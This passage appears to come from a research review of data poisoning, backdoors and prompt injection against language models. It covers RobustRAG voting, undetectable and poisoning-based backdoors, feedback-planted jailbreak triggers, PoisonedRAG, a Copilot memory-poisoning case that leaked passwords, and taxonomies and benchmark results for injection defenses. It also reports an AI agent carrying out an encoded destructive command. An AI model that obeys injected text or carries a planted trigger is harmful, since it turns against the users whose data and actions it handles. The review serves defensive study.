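The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On small color photographs, which are harder to learn from, they could do so against nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is right, this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the limit, provided each model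 uses its data as efficiently as possible.

The method would be impractical for pretraining a language model. A guarantee against 250 planted documents needs a margin above 500 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 501 models and have them all agree. Each would learn from about 0.2% of the text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of 260 billion tokens is enough for a model with 13 billion parameters, but each share is enough for only about 26 million.

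### The same vote at run time

Voting takes fewer resources when the items are documents that a running system looks up. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages related to a question and gives them to the model. An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so one malicious passage can determine the whole answer.

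*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages, then combines the answers. The model does not need to be retrained.

For multiple-choice questions, the system can combine the answers from each passage by a plain vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked original. If six of the remaining nine support one answer and three support another, the attacker can raise the second answer only to four votes, which still loses. When the attacker can insert $k$ passages, the margin among the remaining originals has to exceed only $k$, not $2k$, because the count already excludes the votes that the attacker could remove.

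Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final reply from them. Each keyword counts only once per answer, however often a malicious passage repeats it. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate prompts.

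Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one malicious passage among ten. Without an attack, it correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passage said. In the attacks they ran, success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%. Some of these attacks used passages that stated falsehoods, and others used passages that gave the model commands. RobustRAG defends against both because its vote limits a passage's influence whatever it contains.

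The guarantee transferred from training to run time because it depends only on how many votes each planted item can affect. However, it needs several independent sources, and good passages must outnumber bad ones. It doesn't protect the email assistant when its owner asks for a summary of one message, because there are no other passages to outvote that message.

### Backdoors without poisoned data

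A backdoor is planted during training, but it can later act like an adversarial example against the running model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) considers a company that pays someone else to train its classifier. A dishonest trainer can build in a check based on a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key holder can then change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find such a change or tell the classifier from an honestly trained one by testing it.

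Ordinary adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, and anyone with enough access can search for them. A dishonest trainer can plant additional weaknesses that only one person can use, so testing the model against ordinary attacks would not reveal them.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for one type of learning algorithm, a trainer can plant a backdoor that a defender would not find even by inspecting the whole model and its training data. The trainer uses the right data and the right algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so checking the data for poisoning doesn't help.

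The word "backdoor" covers two threat models, one in which the attacker controls the training process and one in which the attacker can only add examples to the data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the impossibility result for dishonest trainers does not extend to attackers who can only poison data in the usual way, by pairing chosen inputs with the behavior they want.

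The proof works because an attacker can plant such a backdoor only by teaching the model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If a model can learn the rule from the attacker's examples through ordinary training, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

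That is more encouraging for developers than Goldwasser's result, but it assumes the defender has a representative set of triggers and non-triggers. Obtaining them may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

Looking for odd examples in the data may not reveal the triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that without some assumption about the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. In the email company's training set, every message with a certain newsletter's footer might be legitimate, and an attacker's trigger phrase produces the same pattern. They built a detector by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, so it works only when that is true. Knowing who sent the messages would help whether or not that assumption holds.

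### Jailbreaks planted during training

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied an attack that is both data poisoning and an attack on a running system. Developers often train chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An attacker who contributes some of these comparisons can mark harmful answers as preferred whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. Later, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a forbidden request and get an answer.

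Planting the trigger is data poisoning, and using it is a jailbreak. A developer who thinks only of jailbreaks might test thousands of prompts without the trigger and conclude that the model is safe. Souly and colleagues saw the same problem when they planted a similar trigger during the later training of Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present but usually refused when it was missing or replaced by a similar phrase. As in pretraining, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

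Defenses from both categories are useful here. Checking the feedback data may prevent the backdoor. If that fails, a filter on the chatbot's replies can still block the harmful answer.

### Names that point to the wrong defense

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that "poisoning" is too broad a term, because the attacker may be corrupting training data, a document collection, a tool's description or an assistant's memory. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* lists attacks on retrieval alongside attacks on pretraining. The opposite confusion occurs with "virtual prompt injection", which Jun Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023. In this attack, the attacker poisons the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. On certain topics, the model then behaves as if someone had added an instruction to the user's prompt.

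| Name | What the attacker corrupts | Defense a reader might expect | Defense needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Documents that a running system searches | Cleaning the training data and retraining | Limits on who can add documents, and voting across passages |
| Memory poisoning | Notes that an assistant keeps between conversations | Cleaning the training data and retraining | Checks when the assistant saves or reuses a note |
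| Virtual prompt injection | Training examples | A filter for commands in incoming text | Checks on the training examples |

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) state in *PoisonedRAG* that their attack does not poison any training data. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection that a RAG system searches. The texts must rank high enough for the system to retrieve them and must lead the model to give the false answer. With five texts added per question to a collection of 2.7 million, the system gave the false answer 97% of the time on one set of questions.

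Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, close to the smallest share in the pretraining study, but such a small share can work here for a different reason. The search discards nearly all the clean texts before they reach the model, so five malicious passages can be most of what it receives. Adding a million more clean documents on other subjects would not help.

A prompt injection filter may not help either, since the texts can make false claims without giving any commands. Zou and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the question and filtering out improbable text, two defenses borrowed from work on jailbreaks, gave too little protection. But recovery is much simpler than after real data poisoning, because the operator can delete the five texts without retraining the model.

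### When an assistant remembers an attack

Memory poisoning is the hardest attack to classify because it usually begins as an indirect prompt injection but has the delay and persistence of data poisoning. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026), Giorgio Severi described ordinary prompt injection as transient and memory poisoning as persistent.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The user asked for a summary of a shared document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. Copilot summarized it properly and asked whether the information was helpful. When the user replied, Copilot saved the attacker's rule to its memory. In later conversations, the rule made Copilot send the user's passwords to an outside server. According to Rehberger's own account, *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (Embrace The Red),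 Microsoft reported the memory weakness fixed in December 2025 and resolved the data leak in March 2026.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show a gap in information-flow control, which restricts what untrusted text can cause an agent to do. The system can label the document untrusted on the first day. Days later, the stored rule may enter a new conversation as part of the assistant's own memory, which the system treats as trusted guidance. A defense that worked correctly in each conversation could therefore miss the attack. Chang and colleagues conclude that such systems also need controls on what they write to memory and how they reuse it.

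In principle, the system could store the label with the memory, so that a rule marked "from an untrusted document" would face the same restrictions when the system retrieved it. Microsoft (2026) recommends something close to this in a June post on protecting memory, advising developers to save a memory only when the user legitimately intended it, record where it came from, and check it again for tampering before use. Copilot now runs a classifier over new memories and compares each explicit request to save one with what the user wanted. Microsoft gives no success rates for these checks, so it isn't clear how well they would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

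Labels that record where text came from can also be wrong from the start. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found many real attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories. A link on a web page opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember that a certain company was the best choice. The user didn't write that text, but it arrives in the user's message, which most defenses against injection treat as trusted. Asking the user to confirm each new memory would catch some of these attempts, and Rehberger recommends that assistants suggest memories instead of saving them automatically when the user's intention is unclear.

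A poisoned memory is easier to clean up than poisoned training data, because it is readable text that can be deleted without retraining the model. But someone has to notice it first. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still said that changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, which a company's security staff use to investigate attacks. By June, Microsoft said that Copilot recorded these changes.

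## How finely prompt injection should be divided

An instruction saved to an assistant's memory can get past a defense that stops ordinary prompt injections, as the attack on Copilot showed. A category may be too broad if its attacks need different defenses. Two taxonomies from autumn 2026 divide prompt injection further. Chang and colleagues, from Microsoft and two universities, classify each attack together with the user's request and the system under attack. PIAtlas, by Damianakis and Psounis, classifies only the injected text.

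### Nine questions about each attack

Chang and colleagues cover only indirect injection. They describe an attack along nine dimensions, each with two categories, which amounts to answering nine questions.

| Question | Why a defender needs to know |
|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source of the text? | Restrictions on untrusted content don't apply to text from a trusted source |
| Did the attacker split the attack across several texts? | Each part may look harmless to a filter that checks them separately |
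| Can the user see the text? | A person can't catch what the screen doesn't show |
| Can a reader understand it without translating or decoding it? | The model may understand a language or code that the filter doesn't |
| Does it take effect only under some condition? | A trial run that doesn't meet the condition will look normal |
| Does it change what the assistant remembers? | The attack can continue after someone deletes the original text |
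| Does it concern the subject of the user's request? | Limits on the assistant's actions can block an unrelated task, but not a false total in a requested summary |
| Does it change which actions the assistant takes, or only their content? | A check on the list of actions will miss an expected payment to the wrong account |
| Does it stop the assistant from finishing the user's task? | A correct answer doesn't rule out a harmful side effect |

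A new dimension should be added only if no existing dimension captures the difference and changing the category changes which defenses work, what they have to observe or what they have to assume. Under this rule, a company would not separate emails that ask for the payroll file from emails that ask for the customer list, since the same defenses apply to both.

The rule is less strict than it looks, because nearly any property of an attack matters to some defense. For example, whether the user can see the text matters mainly when the defense relies on a person to check it. Chang and colleagues justify each dimension by reasoning about how defenses work. Their one experiment with defenses changed three categories at once, so it can't show how much each one matters.

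Nine two-way questions give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. A company can rule out many of them for its own system. If its email assistant keeps no memory between conversations, for instance, no attack can change that memory, which leaves 256.

### One sentence under two requests

As with the IT department's email, whether a command is an attack can depend on the user's request. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to an address given below. If the user asked for a summary, an assistant that sends the report has followed an injection. If the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, sending the report is correct, and a filter that deletes the sentence keeps the assistant from doing its job.

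Whether a request is an attack can also depend on who sent it. An email asking for details of a planned stock market listing may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. Even a request from a trusted sender may be an attack, because an insider may be malicious or the system may have labeled the source wrongly.

For these reasons, Chang and colleagues make the request and the system part of what they classify.

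### What the benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues first tried their questions on six publicly documented vulnerabilities in real products. No two had the same set of answers, but the six had been picked for their differences, so this doesn't show how varied attacks usually are. One case does show that a single answer can matter. Claude, operating a computer, rejected a destructive command in a PDF of setup instructions when it was in plain text, but carried it out when the attacker had encoded it.

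They then examined nine benchmarks. Most of the attacks were visible, could be read without decoding, were contained in a single text, had no trigger condition, and did not alter the assistant's memory. Most of the exceptions came from specialized benchmarks. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its variety. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public contest, has 208,095 attack texts but only four scenarios.

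The nine questions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of answers, for 144 in all. Nineteen of these combinations, about 13%, appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. Each question has one answer that usually takes more work to set up in a test, and 15 of the 19 untested combinations pair two such answers. The 13% figure can understate how much is untested for a particular defense, because a combination counted as tested if it appeared in just one benchmark, and a developer may use only one or two of the nine.

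To test whether such gaps hide real weaknesses, Chang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 40 cases from AgentDojo's office tasks. Each new attack depended on a condition, was about the subject of the user's request, and changed only the content of the assistant's actions. They ran the original and rewritten cases on GPT-5.6 Luna without a defense and with four defenses, and also tested a version of SecAlign.

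Every original attack failed in all six setups. Of the 40 rewritten attacks, seven succeeded against Luna without a defense, eight with MELON and one with CaMeL. A small text classifier and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections, each let three through. Seven succeeded against SecAlign. A developer who tested only the original attacks could not have told these defenses apart.

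MELON's result fits the reasoning behind the question about conditions. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request masked and looks for suspicious similarities between its actions in the two runs. An injection that waits for a particular request may do nothing in the masked run. However, with only 40 cases, the difference between seven and eight successes is not meaningful, and the rewriting sometimes changed the user's request or what counted as success. The experiment shows that the original test was too easy, but not which of the three changes made the new one harder.

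### Dividing by how the text works

Damianakis and Psounis asked which parts of an injected text an attacker can change while still requesting the same action. They found six and gave each its own class. The six parts are based on a simplified account of how a model processes text, in which the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognizes an instruction, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the situation and chooses a form of reply.

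They also merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, and a language model labeled 8,663 of them. The labeled set contains 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest, where people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defenses. The table gives the share of each group that used each class. One attack can belong to several classes.

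| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to read | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason for complying | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

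People attacking live defenses used spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering much more than the attacks in the benchmarks did. The agent benchmarks that developers commonly use contain only two to four of the six classes, so a defense can score well on one of them without being tested against the other classes.

The contest figures come from a single contest and describe what people tried. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites Google DeepMind tests that give stronger evidence that a missing technique matters. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular kind of structural spoofing. The general attacker adapted but did not make full use of a technique that worked better.

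Damianakis and Psounis checked their six classes against the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes. They could place 779 in at least one class. The remaining 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reached the model, and none required a seventh class. This is a fairly weak test, since the people who designed the classes also decided which categories fell outside them. But it did show that earlier work often omitted structural spoofing, which had a category in only eight of the 29 schemes they compared in most detail.

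In PIAtlas, a new class must require its own kind of defense and appear in at least three independent sources. This rule resembles the one for the nine dimensions. The 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques within the classes don't each need their own kind of defense.

### Where the two taxonomies disagree

PIAtlas classifies the sentence about the completed report as instruction manipulation, whatever the user asked for, because it puts plain commands in that class. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as text that overrides a trusted instruction, so they would agree that obeying the sentence is legitimate if the user requested it. But their labels describe text already identified as an attack, so the labels can't help identify one.

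Their classes also leave out some differences that matter to a defender. One email might ask the assistant to forward the payroll file, and another might ask it to remember to forward every future payroll file. PIAtlas can put both in the same class, because it treats memory as another route by which text reaches the model. Defending against the second email would still require an extra control on what the assistant saves.

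The nine dimensions have the opposite gap. A plain command and a forged system message can get the same nine answers, but deleting forged markers, as StruQ does, stops only the forged message. Under Chang and colleagues' own rule, that difference should have its own dimension. They don't claim their list is complete, and they allow additions that meet the rule.

The two taxonomies give different impressions of LLMail-Inject. It looks narrow when sorted by its four scenarios but varied when sorted by wording, where five of the six classes are present or common enough to count. Testers should therefore say what kind of variety a benchmark has.

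Classifying text alone has a practical advantage, because many datasets don't record enough about the system. AgentDojo, for example, doesn't specify which sources the assistant trusts, so Chang and colleagues could not answer the question about trust for it.

There is also some evidence that an injection can work largely regardless of the user's request. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimized injections across several tasks at once, and these still worked on new tasks and in new domains. However, injections optimized on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Neither taxonomy has a category for the target model, which mattered more than the task here.

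### What finer division costs

Each new scheme makes results harder to compare. *AttackEval* (2026) sorts injections into three groups by how they evade defenses, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses six strategy types, and *BASIS* (2026) uses six attack types. Two defenses that each did well on "all six types" may have been tested on very different attacks. Judging by their names, five of the *BASIS* types correspond to the five attacks in an older benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. That benchmark's templates fall into only two of PIAtlas's six classes.

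Damianakis and Psounis reply that this confusion is why the field needs a shared scheme, and they offer PIAtlas. Chang and colleagues want developers to state which categories they tested and which they left out, rather than claim protection against prompt injection as a whole. Either proposal would help if people agreed to use it, but for now each adds another vocabulary.

Finer labels are also harder to apply consistently. When Damianakis and Psounis compared the language model's labels with one author's on 300 attacks, agreement was 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The nine questions sometimes require a judgment about the task. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different subjects, but a travel company might reasonably treat them as one. They suggest that each company define such boundaries for its own product. That would make the labels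 more useful to the company but make its results harder to compare with anyone else's.

Another risk is that developers will build defenses around named tricks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents DeFuse, a detector for injections that wait for a trigger. It caught 88.0% of new examples and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless documents. The new examples used unfamiliar phrases, but a generator assembled them from the same five kinds of parts as the training examples, so the test is weak evidence of how well DeFuse would catch triggered attacks built in some other way. Adding more specialized detectors would also increase false alarms. If a company ran six with that false alarm rate and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about a quarter of its harmless documents.

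Training on too few kinds of attack can even make a model more vulnerable to other kinds. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which another team added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, most of them based on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis propose training on attacks from every class. That could reduce the problem, but a developer could still fit a defense to the examples that represent each class. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites studies in which detectors similarly scored better on attacks from familiar datasets than on attacks from a dataset left out of training.

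Real attacks also combine categories. The median benchmark template in PIAtlas used two classes and three techniques. Damianakis and Psounis handle this by labeling the relevant words instead of assigning the whole attack to one class. Chang and colleagues allow for combinations by answering nine yes-or-no questions about every attack. But testing all 512 combinations with 40 cases each would take 20,480 runs for every defense, and a tenth question would double that.

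Testing each class alone and in pairs is a reasonable compromise. Six classes give only 21 cases to test, and 77% of the benchmark templates used one or two classes. None of the thirteen real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined needed more than three classes. They acknowledge, however, that the decisive trick in many of those incidents was how the attacker delivered or hid the text, which PIAtlas doesn't classify.

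### Whether finer division has improved a defense

*AlignSentinel* provides the most direct comparison of finer and coarser divisions. Its detector uses three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that fit it, and text without relevant instructions. The paper also tests a two-class version that only separates conflicting instructions from everything else. In tests of indirect injection across eight subject areas, the extra class reduced the average false alarm rate from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Both versions missed fewer than 1% of attacks.

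Giving the detector information about the task made a larger difference. Another detector, trained on the same examples but reading only the text, missed about 5% of indirect injections. On direct injection, it missed about 17% and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless prompts, while the three-class detector made almost no errors. The detectors also differed in design, so the task information may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results support including the user's request in the classification more than they support adding categories.

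Other divisions have made little difference to detection. In *BASIS*, a detector trained on any one of six attack types worked well on the other five, and training on all six mainly made its confidence scores more accurate. This defense could have treated the six types as one, although none of the attacks were adapted to the detector. Akinrele and Gowda built a score from signs of named mechanisms, such as attempts to override instructions or imitate a system message. Adding it to a strong text classifier gave small gains in some tests. It also gave operators a readable reason for each warning, which may be useful even when accuracy barely changes.

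Finer categories have been more useful for building the attackers used in testing. Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas to guide an automated attacker against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and it succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques. The best of three competing attackers succeeded with 22. But the guided attacker succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios, compared with 84.1% for a competitor that relied on a few reliable techniques. The researchers also used PIAtlas to measure variety, which favors an attacker built around it. When they measured variety without the taxonomy, their attacker led in the scenarios that a standard attack couldn't break, but not across all scenarios.

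Those varied attacks could be useful training data, but Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on them. The closest evidence they cite is about jailbreaks. Models trained on the same number of examples resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better when the examples covered more skills. To run a similar experiment with prompt injection, researchers could train one model on attacks from all six classes and another on the same number of attacks from only two, then have people who know how each model was trained attack both.
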